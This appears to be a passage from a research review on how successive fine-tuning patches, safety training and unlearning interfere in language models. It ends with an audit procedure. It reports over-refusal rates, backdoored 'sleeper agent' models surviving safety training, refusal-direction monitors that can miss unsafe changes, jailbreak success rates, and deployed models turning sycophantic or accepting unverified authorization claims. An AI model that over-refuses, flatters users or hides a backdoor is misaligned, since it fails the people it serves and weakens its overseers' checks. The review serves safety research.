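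### Some groups lose more protection than others

Safety losses can be larger for some groups than the average score shows. Ung and colleagues define *biased forgetting* as one group's loss minus the average loss. In the worst case, a model's ability to recognize toxic statements about one group fell 10.1 points more than average.

In ToxiGen, which covers 13 groups, the loss was largest for statements about Muslims, whichever capability task came second. Statements about Jewish and Native American people were also among the five worst affected. In BBQ, questions about age and disability were consistently among the worst affected of nine categories. The rankings were similar after different tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

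### Coexistence through replay

Replay can make safety training and new tasks coexist. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated two forms of it. Both added the same 500 requests to each round of fine-tuning, 350 of them harmful and 150 harmless but similar to harmful ones:

- *Answer replay* trains the model on supplied answers, which refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones.
- *Output matching* trains the model to reproduce the original model's scores for each possible next token in those answers.

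The total loss is:

task loss + β × answer loss + α × output mismatch

Setting α or β to zero turns off one form, so the researchers could test each alone. The table shows averages over three task orders. Over-refusal here is the share of harmless requests the model refused in OR-Bench-hard, a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

| Method | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
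|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Answer replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Without replay, fine-tuning made both models refuse harmful and harmless requests less often. Llama's over-refusal rate fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, while attacks on it succeeded more often.

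Answer replay nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless ones in this test. Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9% on XSTest, an easier test. Output matching caused little extra refusal because it kept each model close to its original behaviour. That was good for Llama's safety but left Mistral complying with nearly half of the harmful requests.

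Changing the mix of examples shifted this balance. In two orders on Mistral, using both forms of replay with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests cut over-refusal by 11 and 15 points, but attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

The models learned the new tasks about equally well with and without replay, so safety training didn't block the later learning. But a developer who checked only attack success and task scores would miss the model's new tendency to refuse harmless requests.

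Alssum and colleagues had more success with output matching because their original model had just undergone safety training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, matching reduced attack success from 66.0% to 0.5%, while the mathematics score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. When a tenth of the new data was harmful, attack success was 2.3% with matching and 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 14.4%. Reducing the stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised attack success only to 3.5%.

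They also tested *learning without forgetting*, which keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to that of the safe model and needs no stored safety examples. With a tenth of the data harmful, it had the best balance, with 2.7% attack success and only 3.0% over-refusal. When the harmful share doubled, attack success rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for output matching.

### Why preserving the refusal direction doesn't ensure safety

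A developer might try to detect lost safety by examining the model's internal activity. Earlier research linked refusal to a single direction in this activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far fine-tuning rotated this *refusal direction*, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the direction hasn't moved and 0 means it is at right angles to the original.

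On Mistral, output matching kept the direction's similarity at 0.976, but attack success was 46.7%. Answer replay and ordinary fine-tuning rotated the direction by nearly the same amount, to similarities of 0.718 and 0.737, yet answer replay had the lowest attack success (1.0%) and ordinary fine-tuning had the highest (69.6%).

The direction can also become less important to the model's refusals. Suppressing it in each fine-tuned Llama model removed 71% of refusals after output matching but only 6% after answer replay. After answer replay, refusal may depend on several directions, or on a single different one that measurements at another layer would reveal. Either way, a monitor that tracked only the original direction could give a false alarm about a safe model or miss a change in an unsafe one.

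### Selecting the new data or repairing the model afterwards

Replay requires a stock of safety examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, instead leave out some of the new task data. They calculate each example's *gradient*, which shows how training on it would change the weights, and keep the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median size. The table shows attack success averaged over the four stages of a four-task sequence.

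| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Random selection helped a little, perhaps because less training does less damage, but selection by gradient helped much more. Choosing the smallest gradients was safest but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing medium ones. The method increased computation by about 51%.

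The final model could perform poorly despite these averages. On Llama, attack success with medium gradients had a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the four stages.

They found that the examples with the largest gradients were often short-answer tasks, which require much shorter answers than the model usually gives. This fits Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's finding that ending with science questions did the most harm. It fits less well with the results of Alssum and colleagues, in which classifying film reviews did far less damage than mathematics. A developer therefore can't judge which data are safe to use from answer length alone.

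Another option is to repair the model after fine-tuning. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) train a safety patch for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. They simulate fine-tuning on harmful data and train a LoRA patch on the model as the damage increases. They also train the patch on ordinary tasks so that it doesn't destroy what customers have taught the model. The company can then add this one patch to any customer's version of the same model.

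Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the models gave safe replies to 2–18% of harmful requests. The patch raised that share to 100% in all six tests. When customers' data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, the patched models gave safe replies to 94–100% of harmful requests, and their task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched model's.

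The TRACE experiments are strong evidence that a later safety patch can coexist with earlier task training. By comparison, strengthening a repair called RESTA raised safety from 10.5% to 74.4% but reduced accuracy on a summarization task from 50.4% to 6.3%. The TRACE experiments don't measure over-refusal, though, and their task scores wouldn't reveal it because summaries, database queries and mathematics problems rarely resemble harmful requests.

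The omission matters because other repairs increase over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested SafeLoRA, which restricts fine-tuning updates to directions associated with safety training. On Llama, it cut attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%.

### Blocking: earlier training that resists later training

Protecting safety training too strongly can prevent a model from learning a new task. Alssum and colleagues tested *elastic weight consolidation*, which estimates how much each weight matters to earlier training and penalizes changes to the important ones. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on code, the method reduced attack success from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model solved only 8.5% of coding problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The linear theory predicts this outcome when old and new learning depend on the same directions.

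For safety, the more worrying case is earlier harmful training that blocks a later safety patch. The best evidence comes from OneShot, a rival method in the TRACE experiments that briefly retrains a damaged model on a small set of safety examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a safe reply after this retraining.

| Earlier harmful training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
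|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 100% | 36% |
| 500 examples | 67% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples | 13% | 2% |

On Llama, the same repair worked completely after the smallest set of harmful examples and almost not at all after the largest. The three sets also differed in content, so size may not be the only cause. On Qwen, the results did not fall steadily as the sets grew. In a cleaner comparison on Qwen, increasing the number of passes through the same 100 examples from 5 to 30 reduced safety after the repair from 36% to 23%.

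The resistance was only partial. A brief repair was inadequate after harmful training, but the TRACE patch restored at least 98.7% safety even after 30 passes. Ordinary training may leave less resistance. When Ung and colleagues returned to a safety task after capability training, 5% of the original safety data restored most of the lost performance.

None of these tests can confirm blocking, because none includes a control model that had learned neither the safe nor the harmful behaviour before it received the same safety training.

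A more general theory is that the original training on huge amounts of text makes a model resistant to all later safety training. Bach and colleagues draw on *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024), which describes two effects. *Resistance* makes the model's original behaviour hard to change, and *rebound* pulls the model back towards that behaviour when later training disturbs it. In this theory, both effects occur because the original training data is much larger than the data used later. Resistance is what memory researchers call proactive interference.

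Bach and colleagues found some support for rebound. Training a model on the examples with the largest gradients left its outputs closer to those of the version without safety training than training on examples with medium gradients did. But the gradients pointed only weakly towards that earlier version, and the pattern differed between Qwen and Llama. Rebound also explains the loss of a safety patch more directly than it explains why a new one would fail.

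*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early example of unwanted behaviour that survives safety training. The researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Several standard safety training methods failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

This resembles blocking, because the earlier training limits what the safety training achieves. But if the safety examples never contain the trigger, they may not change the triggered behaviour, just as an edit doesn't change a fact with a different key. The safe and unsafe behaviours would then coexist, each in response to different prompts. Repeating the safety training with the trigger included would help distinguish the two explanations, but a developer can do that only after discovering the trigger.

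## Recovery experiments: whether an overridden change is erased or hidden

When a later patch overrides an earlier one, the earlier change may be erased, or it may be hidden, meaning that the model still stores it but no longer uses it. A developer can often restore a hidden correction with a little training, but has to teach an erased one again. With unlearning, however, the developer wants the material erased, because hidden material can come back.

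### Why a low score is ambiguous

A model scores each candidate answer and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the hospital assistant gives the new director a score of 5 and the old director a score of 3, so it names the new one. A later patch could either lower the new director's score to 0 or leave it at 5 and raise the old director's to 7. In both cases the assistant wrongly names the old director, and its retention score is zero. But in the second case the correction is intact, and anything that removes the old director's extra four points will make the assistant name the new director again.

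To test whether an overridden change was erased or hidden, researchers change the prompt or briefly retrain the model. Retraining is a flawed test because it may teach the model the answer again. Researchers have two ways to avoid this problem.

- **Held-out recovery:** they retrain the model on part of the lost material and test it on the rest. Learning who runs other hospitals can't tell a model who runs this one, so if that answer returns, the model must have stored it.
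- **Relearning savings:** they retrain the model on the lost item itself and measure how much less training it needs than a model that never learned the item. If the first needs three updates and the second needs four, the savings are 25%. Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same measure on human memory in 1885.

Savings mean little without a control model that has had the same exposure to everything except the fact. A model trained often on a name, an answer word and a question format will learn to connect them faster than a model trained on none of them, even if it never learned the fact.

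A well-controlled recovery shows that some of the overridden change survived, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the change was erased, because a stronger test might still find it.

### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a held-out test on a language model they trained from scratch. They first trained the model on details about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and after that about 20,000 new ones. Because the people were invented, the model could not infer facts about one person from facts about another.

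Accuracy on the first set of questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on the new people. The researchers took copies of the model from many points in training, retrained each on half of those questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. Copies from the end of training scored 96%, compared with about 20% without the retraining.

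Ordinary accuracy is measured on only the first token of the answer, while recovered accuracy is measured on whether the whole answer matches. The recovery is more impressive as a result, because the higher score was measured under the stricter rule.

The model had learned the recovered facts in its original reading. The first round of question training only taught it to answer questions about facts it already had, an ability Zheng and colleagues call *task alignment*. This ability is the part of the experiment that most resembles a patch, and it had to be retrained on questions about tens of thousands of people. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that later training can leave older knowledge in place, but weaker evidence that one patch survives another.

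The weight changes support this reading. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these steps mainly undid that training. Later steps used different directions, especially in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while other methods that stored no old data reached 22% at most. But 44% is still far below the 96% that retraining recovered, so much of the model's stored knowledge remained inaccessible.

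Zheng and colleagues saw a similar return in a safety test. A small amount of fine-tuning cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training on ten refusals brought them back to about 99%. But the test had no control, and a model that had never had safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples. Quick repair isn't guaranteed either, because the OneShot repair often failed after heavier harmful training.

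### Savings for single facts

The missing control is the main contribution of Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. Zhou fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts, for instance that Myrorak's element is zoridium, and gave separate copies of the model different histories:

| History | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
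| Control | A different fact about Myrorak, and that some other entity's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

Zhou then trained every copy on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no replay, and retrained each copy on the correct fact at the point in the stream where the learned facts had weakened most.

In all three runs, the model relearned facts it had been taught before faster than it learned control facts. Teaching a new fact took about four updates, and having learned it before saved roughly 0.7 of an update, or 18%. Nearly all of the advantage came in the first few updates. The effect is much smaller than the near-total recovery in the biography experiment, but the two tests measured different things. Zheng and colleagues removed an obstacle that blocked all the old facts at once, whereas Zhou measured what was left of one fact after brief teaching.

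Forgetting in Zhou's experiment was only partial. When relearning began, the model still favoured the right answer more for learned facts than for control facts. The savings persisted after statistical adjustments for this head start, but those adjustments can't rule out every remaining difference. Zhou also tried to remove the head start by overwriting the facts more aggressively, but this wrecked the model. The study therefore doesn't establish whether savings survive complete forgetting.

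The savings hardly changed between steps 50 and 250 of the stream, even though the visible advantage of the learned facts shrank and then partly came back. A developer therefore couldn't have inferred from the size of the drop how much hidden learning remained.

The "wrong" history is also a controlled test of blocking, which the experiments on successive safety patches lacked. The model has learned a mistaken fact and must then learn the correction. Copies with this history needed more training than the controls, by about 5% of what a fresh fact takes, but in two of the three runs the uncertainty range for this difference included zero. The earlier wrong answer therefore slowed the correction slightly, if at all. Blocking may still be stronger in larger models or for facts the model has held longer.

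### What hides the old facts

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) investigated what stops a model from giving an answer it has stored. They trained a small transformer on two sets of 2,000 invented people. Each set drew its answers from a different half of the possible answers, so no hometown in set A appeared in set B. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from set B's half.

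Recall of set A collapsed almost immediately. It partly recovered as training on the new people continued, without any further training on set A, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves instead, recall declined slowly without the initial collapse.

The explanation extends the linear theory of key overlap. Palit and colleagues' simplified model gives every fact a key made of a shared part and an individual part. Any two keys then overlap by about α, the shared part's weight. When the model trains on new facts, the internal state for each *old* fact moves at a rate of about:

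−α × (average error on the new facts)

Early in training, the errors on the new facts all push the model toward answers from set B's half. This moves every old fact's state in the same direction and gives those answers an advantage over the right answers for set A. The effect is the same as the hospital assistant's extra four points, but it applies to thousands of facts at once.

The same calculation explains why the collapse comes so early. The simulations used 128 new facts and an α of 0.5. The common error affects every state with a weight of 0.5, while the error for a single new fact affects its own state with a weight of only 1/128. The model therefore learns what the new facts have in common long before it learns them individually.

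The recovery depends on *normalization*, a step in which the network rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that length and leaves less for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps while the model's guesses about the new people are still wrong. Once the model has learned the facts about them, the shift interferes with the right answers, so training reverses it and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss of those facts.

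Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the common part of the change from the transformer's output scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. This is better evidence than the match between the curves, because the subtraction removes only the proposed cause.

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, and tracked 422 real facts it already knew. Recall of these facts fell and later recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with random employers and birthplaces, but it never recovered when the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers. A plausible explanation is that a product's name often hints at the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't reverse it. This is not proved, because the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

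Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts in both cases, but did some damage to the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the facts that seemed permanently lost were therefore only hidden. A company's updates tend to follow patterns, so they are probably more like the products than like the invented people, and longer training alone probably won't bring back lost answers.

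The return of set A closely resembles spontaneous recovery in people, whose old answers can come back after they stop practising new ones. The transformer, however, recovered set A only because its training on the new facts continued. The resemblance supports the prediction that displaced answers can return, and it is a good reason not to treat one failed test as proof of erasure. It is not evidence that brains and networks hide memories in the same way.

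### Removals that wear off in image models

Repeated unlearning gives hidden material many chances to return, because each removal is a patch on top of the earlier ones. Developers can't always avoid this by batching requests. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask a company, 31 days apart, to delete their data. If the law allows 30 days for each request, the company has to process the first before the second arrives.

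Most of the direct evidence that later removals can bring back what earlier ones removed comes from image models. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) removed nine of an image classifier's 100 classes, three at a time. They call it *forgetting reversal* when the classifier recognises a removed class again after a later removal. The table shows how often the classifier still labelled removed classes correctly, and how well it did at the end on the classes it was meant to keep.

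| Method | First removal, tested at once | Earlier removals after round 2 | Earlier removals after round 3 | Kept classes after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 16.3% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 16.8% | 71.6% |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 78.0% |
| SAFER | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |
| Trained again from scratch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77.2% |

NegGrad trains the classifier to do badly on the removed images. After the second round of removal, the classifier recognised the three classes removed in the first round more than two-thirds of the time. The second round didn't use any images of those classes, so the classifier can't have learned them again, and the first round must have hidden them rather than erased them.

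With SCRUB and SAFER, the removed classes stayed at 0% on this test through three rounds, so reversal isn't inevitable. SAFER, Park and colleagues' own method, trains the classifier to score each removed class below the highest-scoring class it keeps. A class can stay at 0% and still be easy to relearn, so these results don't show that the classifier lost the information.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, found a similar effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After they removed several image classes in turn, accuracy partly recovered on some of the classes removed earlier. They call this *knowledge re-emergence* and attribute it to updates that change the same weight in opposite directions. If one removal lowers a weight by 0.3 and the next raises it by 0.2, only a third of the first change is left.

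Their method, CATA, stores the update for each removal, calculated from the original model. For each weight, it finds whether the increases or the decreases have the larger total, discards the updates in the other direction, and averages the rest. In the example, it keeps the full reduction of 0.3. The second removal then has no effect on that weight, so protecting old removals this way could in principle weaken new ones.

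### When earlier removals make later ones harder

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, report both kinds of interference in image classifiers. Over a long sequence of removals, new removals became less effective (*forward failure*) and removed material came back (*backward failure*). They call the whole pattern *plasticity collapse*, but only when the classifier still does its ordinary work well.

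Their theory starts from a simple linear model that unlearns by increasing its error on the removed data. One removal changes the weights θ as follows:

new θ = (I + M) × old θ − b

Here I leaves the weights unchanged, and M and b depend on the removed data. M enlarges the part of the weights that lies along the directions those data use. If many removals use the same directions and each enlarges that part by at least a fraction ρ, then *n* removals multiply it by at least (1 + ρ)ⁿ. If ρ is 5%, a hundred removals would multiply it by at least 130.

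A working model can't have weights that grow like this. Shi and colleagues argue that training must therefore either hold back later updates in those directions, which weakens the new removals, or cancel some of the earlier growth, which brings back what the old ones removed. The growth follows from their assumptions, but the two failures don't follow from the growth alone, because the weights could instead keep growing until the model breaks. Training on data that the model should retain can also counteract the growth if those data use the same directions.

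Forward failure suggests that earlier removals block later ones, but scores can also fall over a sequence because the later requests are harder. Applying the same later removal to an untouched copy of the model would show which explanation is right. Shi and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may also apply to language models, but they tested it only on image classification.

### Repeated removals in language models

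The *MUSE* benchmark included an early test of repeated removals. Lee and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights, removing news articles or the Harry Potter books. The methods that removed the text most effectively also damaged the models' other abilities and coped poorly with successive removal requests.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, added recovery tests. They removed research abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B in up to 100 successive steps, then briefly retrained the model. The first two rows below show the same unlearning method with gentler and harsher settings. The last two show WAGLE, which changes only the weights that matter most to the removed material.

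| Removals, and text used for retraining | Removed material: original, after removals, after retraining | Kept material: original, after removals, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gentler removals, removed text | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| 100 harsher removals, removed text | 78.9%, 0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0%, 1.8% |
| 50 WAGLE removals, kept text | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 65.5%, 55.9%, 58.3% |
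| 50 WAGLE removals, unrelated text | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% | 65.5%, 51.4%, 53.5% |

After the gentler removals, the model seemed to have lost almost everything, but a short retraining restored it. The recovery of the removed material doesn't prove that it was hidden, because the retraining used the same text and there was no control model that had never learned it. The kept material is stronger evidence, because its score rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the retraining didn't include it. At least for that material, the model had mostly lost access to what it knew rather than the knowledge itself.

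The harsher removals left nothing to recover, but only because they destroyed the model. Accuracy on the removed material before retraining was a poor predictor of which model would recover, since it was close to zero in one case and 9% in the other. The models' internal activity was a better predictor. By one measure, it had moved about 12 units from its original state in the model that recovered and about 133 in the one that didn't.

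Of the removals covered here, those in the WAGLE results came closest to lasting in a language model. After retraining, performance on the removed material stayed well below its original level, while performance on the kept material fell much less. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. But the removals were incomplete to begin with, and these tests didn't retrain the model on any of the removed text. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of that text was enough to restore performance. The researchers call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

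Failure to recover material by changing the prompt is even weaker evidence that it was erased. Xu and colleagues found that altered prompts, worked examples and compression all failed to recover material from models that had collapsed after many removals, even when retraining brought it back.

Other studies of language models preserve general ability over a series of removals, which is different from making the early removals last. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, separate the model's internal representations of removed and kept material. This made removed material harder to recover and reduced the damage to the model's usefulness when requests came one after another. But a model could remain very useful after its early removals had worn off, so each removal needs its own test. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, argue that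 their method suits repeated requests because it removes only what the unwanted data added beyond the data the model may keep. That is a good reason to expect less collateral damage, but it doesn't by itself imply that early removals last.

A later patch can revive removed material without being about it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that harmless fine-tuning could revive removed answers in language models, and that sentence structure mattered more than subject. New text about the same people with a different structure revived less than text about other people with the same structure. This is consistent with the finding that models lost more of their safety training when a later task shared its answer format. Rewriting the unwanted material in varied forms before removing it made the removal last better, so unlearning may partly suppress a particular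 way of asking.

### Layered Unlearning

If a single mechanism hides all the removed material, disabling it for one part will bring back the rest. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, try to prevent this by removing material in stages. Suppose a developer wants to remove three sets of documents, A, B and C:

1. The developer trains the model to lose A while keeping B and C. The model can't just suppress everything, so it has to develop a suppressor for A alone.
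2. The developer trains it to lose A and B while keeping C, which adds a suppressor that covers A and B.
3. The developer trains it to lose all three, which adds one that covers everything.

Retraining the model on B disables the two suppressors that cover B. C then comes back, but the remaining suppressor still blocks A. Retraining on A disables all three, and everything comes back. The suppressors therefore protect earlier sets against retraining on later ones, but not the reverse. This is a hypothesis about what happens inside the model, and Qian and colleagues first tested its predictions in two toy problems with two sets each.

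| Toy problem | Retrained on | Tested on | Ordinary unlearning | Layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points on a plane | B | A | 93% | 30% |
| Classifying points on a plane | A | B | 93% | 96% |
| Predicting three-token sequences | B | A | 76% | 51% |
| Predicting three-token sequences | A | B | 78% | 53% |

The point classifier matched the hypothesis, with strong protection for A and none for B. In the sequence model, a one-layer transformer, both sets had some protection, which suggests that the second stage built a suppressor for B alone. Accuracy there had been about 33% before the retraining, so layering more than halved the recovery but did not stop it.

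The researchers then used the method to remove hazardous knowledge and other material from Zephyr-7B, a language model. They found the same one-way barrier with RMU, the unlearning method from the compression experiments. SimNPO, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, gave weaker protection, but it was more even in both directions.

The main limit is that someone who has the material from the first stage can recover more of the rest than someone who has only the material from the last stage. A developer who can choose the order should therefore remove the most sensitive material first. The protection also weakened when the retraining used ordinary text instead of the usual multiple-choice questions. This difference was much harder to see with ordinary unlearning, which gave less protection to begin with.

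Layering is also hard to use when requests arrive over months. The first stage works because the model has to keep B and C, so the developer must know what later requests will cover, or at least have similar text among the data the model keeps. Every later stage trains on all the earlier sets again, so the developer needs a copy of A to keep it removed while removing C, even though A may be the data someone has asked them to delete.

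## How to audit a model that has been patched repeatedly

Researchers who study interference apply the patches themselves and keep an unpatched copy for comparison. Users of a commercial model can do neither, and even its developer can miss harm caused by a combination of changes.

### Regressions in deployed models

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it before launch. This update changed how the model used user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened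 the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The sycophancy may be a case of collateral interference, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so one of the changes could have caused the problem alone and still looked beneficial. Measuring sycophancy in all eight combinations of the three changes, including the model with none of them, would show whether the harm needed more than one change. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other tests and a small user trial had gone well.

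A model's behaviour can also change without the model losing an ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that passed their tests as written fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June version's programs passed, compared with 52% for the March version.

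Their results on prime numbers caused more argument. GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from other numbers fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The March version reasoned step by step, as instructed, while the June version usually gave a bare answer. Without that instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the fall came from the June version not following the instruction.

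Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that Chen and colleagues had found a change in GPT-4's behaviour but no loss of capability. They were responding to the first version of the study, which tested only primes. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March model called almost everything prime and the June model called almost everything composite. Chen and colleagues then added composites too, and the March model still scored 84%.

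The two sets of composites differed in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites in the range that Chen and colleagues sampled have such a factor. A model that detects small factors and otherwise answers "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. A test set with only one level of difficulty can therefore mislead an auditor about what an update changed.

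Companies and outside testers reported several regressions in 2026. The clearest is in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio asked models to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. It tested some versions without classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, so the results showed what the model itself would do. Without classifiers, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all.

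An audit should test the model both with and without its outer safeguards. With the production safeguards on, every variant refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the regression in this variant. It is unclear from this result whether later training overrode the variant's earlier refusals or it never learned them.

Other regressions came alongside improvements. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5, but ignored explicit constraints less often than previous models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its written reasoning has become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The models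 compared may differ in many ways, so these results don't show that one patch damaged another.

### Why outsiders can rarely trace a regression to one patch

Outsiders see only versions of a model, and each version can contain many patches. Versions also follow one another quickly. OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. When behaviour differs between two versions, any of the changes made between them could be responsible, alone or in combination.

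The cause of a change in behaviour may not be in the weights. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A user would have noticed the change without knowing that the weights were the same.

Outsiders also lack the unpatched copy needed to test for blocking, and companies withdraw old versions. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated snapshots available for only a few months. Willison (2023) complained that the lack of release notes made it hard to build dependable software on the models. Published scores can't replace the missing copies. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some scores depend on internal tests or on settings the public can't use. OpenAI also warns that its graders and datasets change, so scores from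 older cards are generally not comparable with new ones.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the right records and copies from the start.

### The steps and the evidence behind them

The audit has seven steps. The evidence for them is uneven, and one part of step 4 rests on analogy with human memory alone.

| Step | Reason for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log every patch | A method that protects old edits protects outdated ones too | Theory and experiments on edits |
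| 2. Keep a fixed test set for each patch | Patches can work on direct questions but fail on paraphrases or harm similar cases | Experiments on edits and safety patches |
| 3. Rerun every set after every patch | Later changes weaken earlier ones | Experiments on models and people |
| 4a. Train the newest patch on an unpatched copy | Earlier learning can hinder later learning | Strong in people, limited in language models |
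| 4b. Apply later patches to that copy too | People with a longer history of learning forget new lists faster | **Analogy alone** |
| 5. Try other orders | The same changes can give different results in a different order | Experiments on fine-tuning, editing and compression |
| 6. Run a recovery test on anything lost | Lost answers are often only hidden | Experiments on models and people |
| 7. Choose rollback, replay or joint retraining | Each suits a different cause of loss | Mostly experiments on facts; less on safety patches |

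### Logging patches and writing their tests

The log should record each patch's purpose, scope and date. An auditor can use the purpose to judge whether a later drop in the patch's performance is damage or an intended override, such as an update made because a company has changed its chief executive again. The scope defines what the patch must leave unchanged. For instance, the hospital assistant's safety patch should stop it from explaining how to poison someone, but not from answering a parent whose child has swallowed detergent.

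For each patch, the log should also record the starting model version, the patch's training data and settings, and the system prompt and classifiers in use. Without these, the developer can't repeat the patch on another copy of the model.

Each patch then needs its own test set, with four kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Patch naming a new hospital director | Patch refusing to help with poisoning |
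|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is the hospital's director? | The request that led to the patch |
| Paraphrased | Who runs the hospital? | The same request reworded, misspelled or translated |
| Implied | Which hospital does the new director run? | The same request spread over several messages |
| Nearby harmless | Who is the head nurse? | Which cleaning products are dangerous to children? |

The implied cases need separate scores because edits often don't carry over to a reversed question, as the marriage example in ConflictEdit showed. If a patch never worked on reversed questions, the model's later failures on them aren't a new loss.

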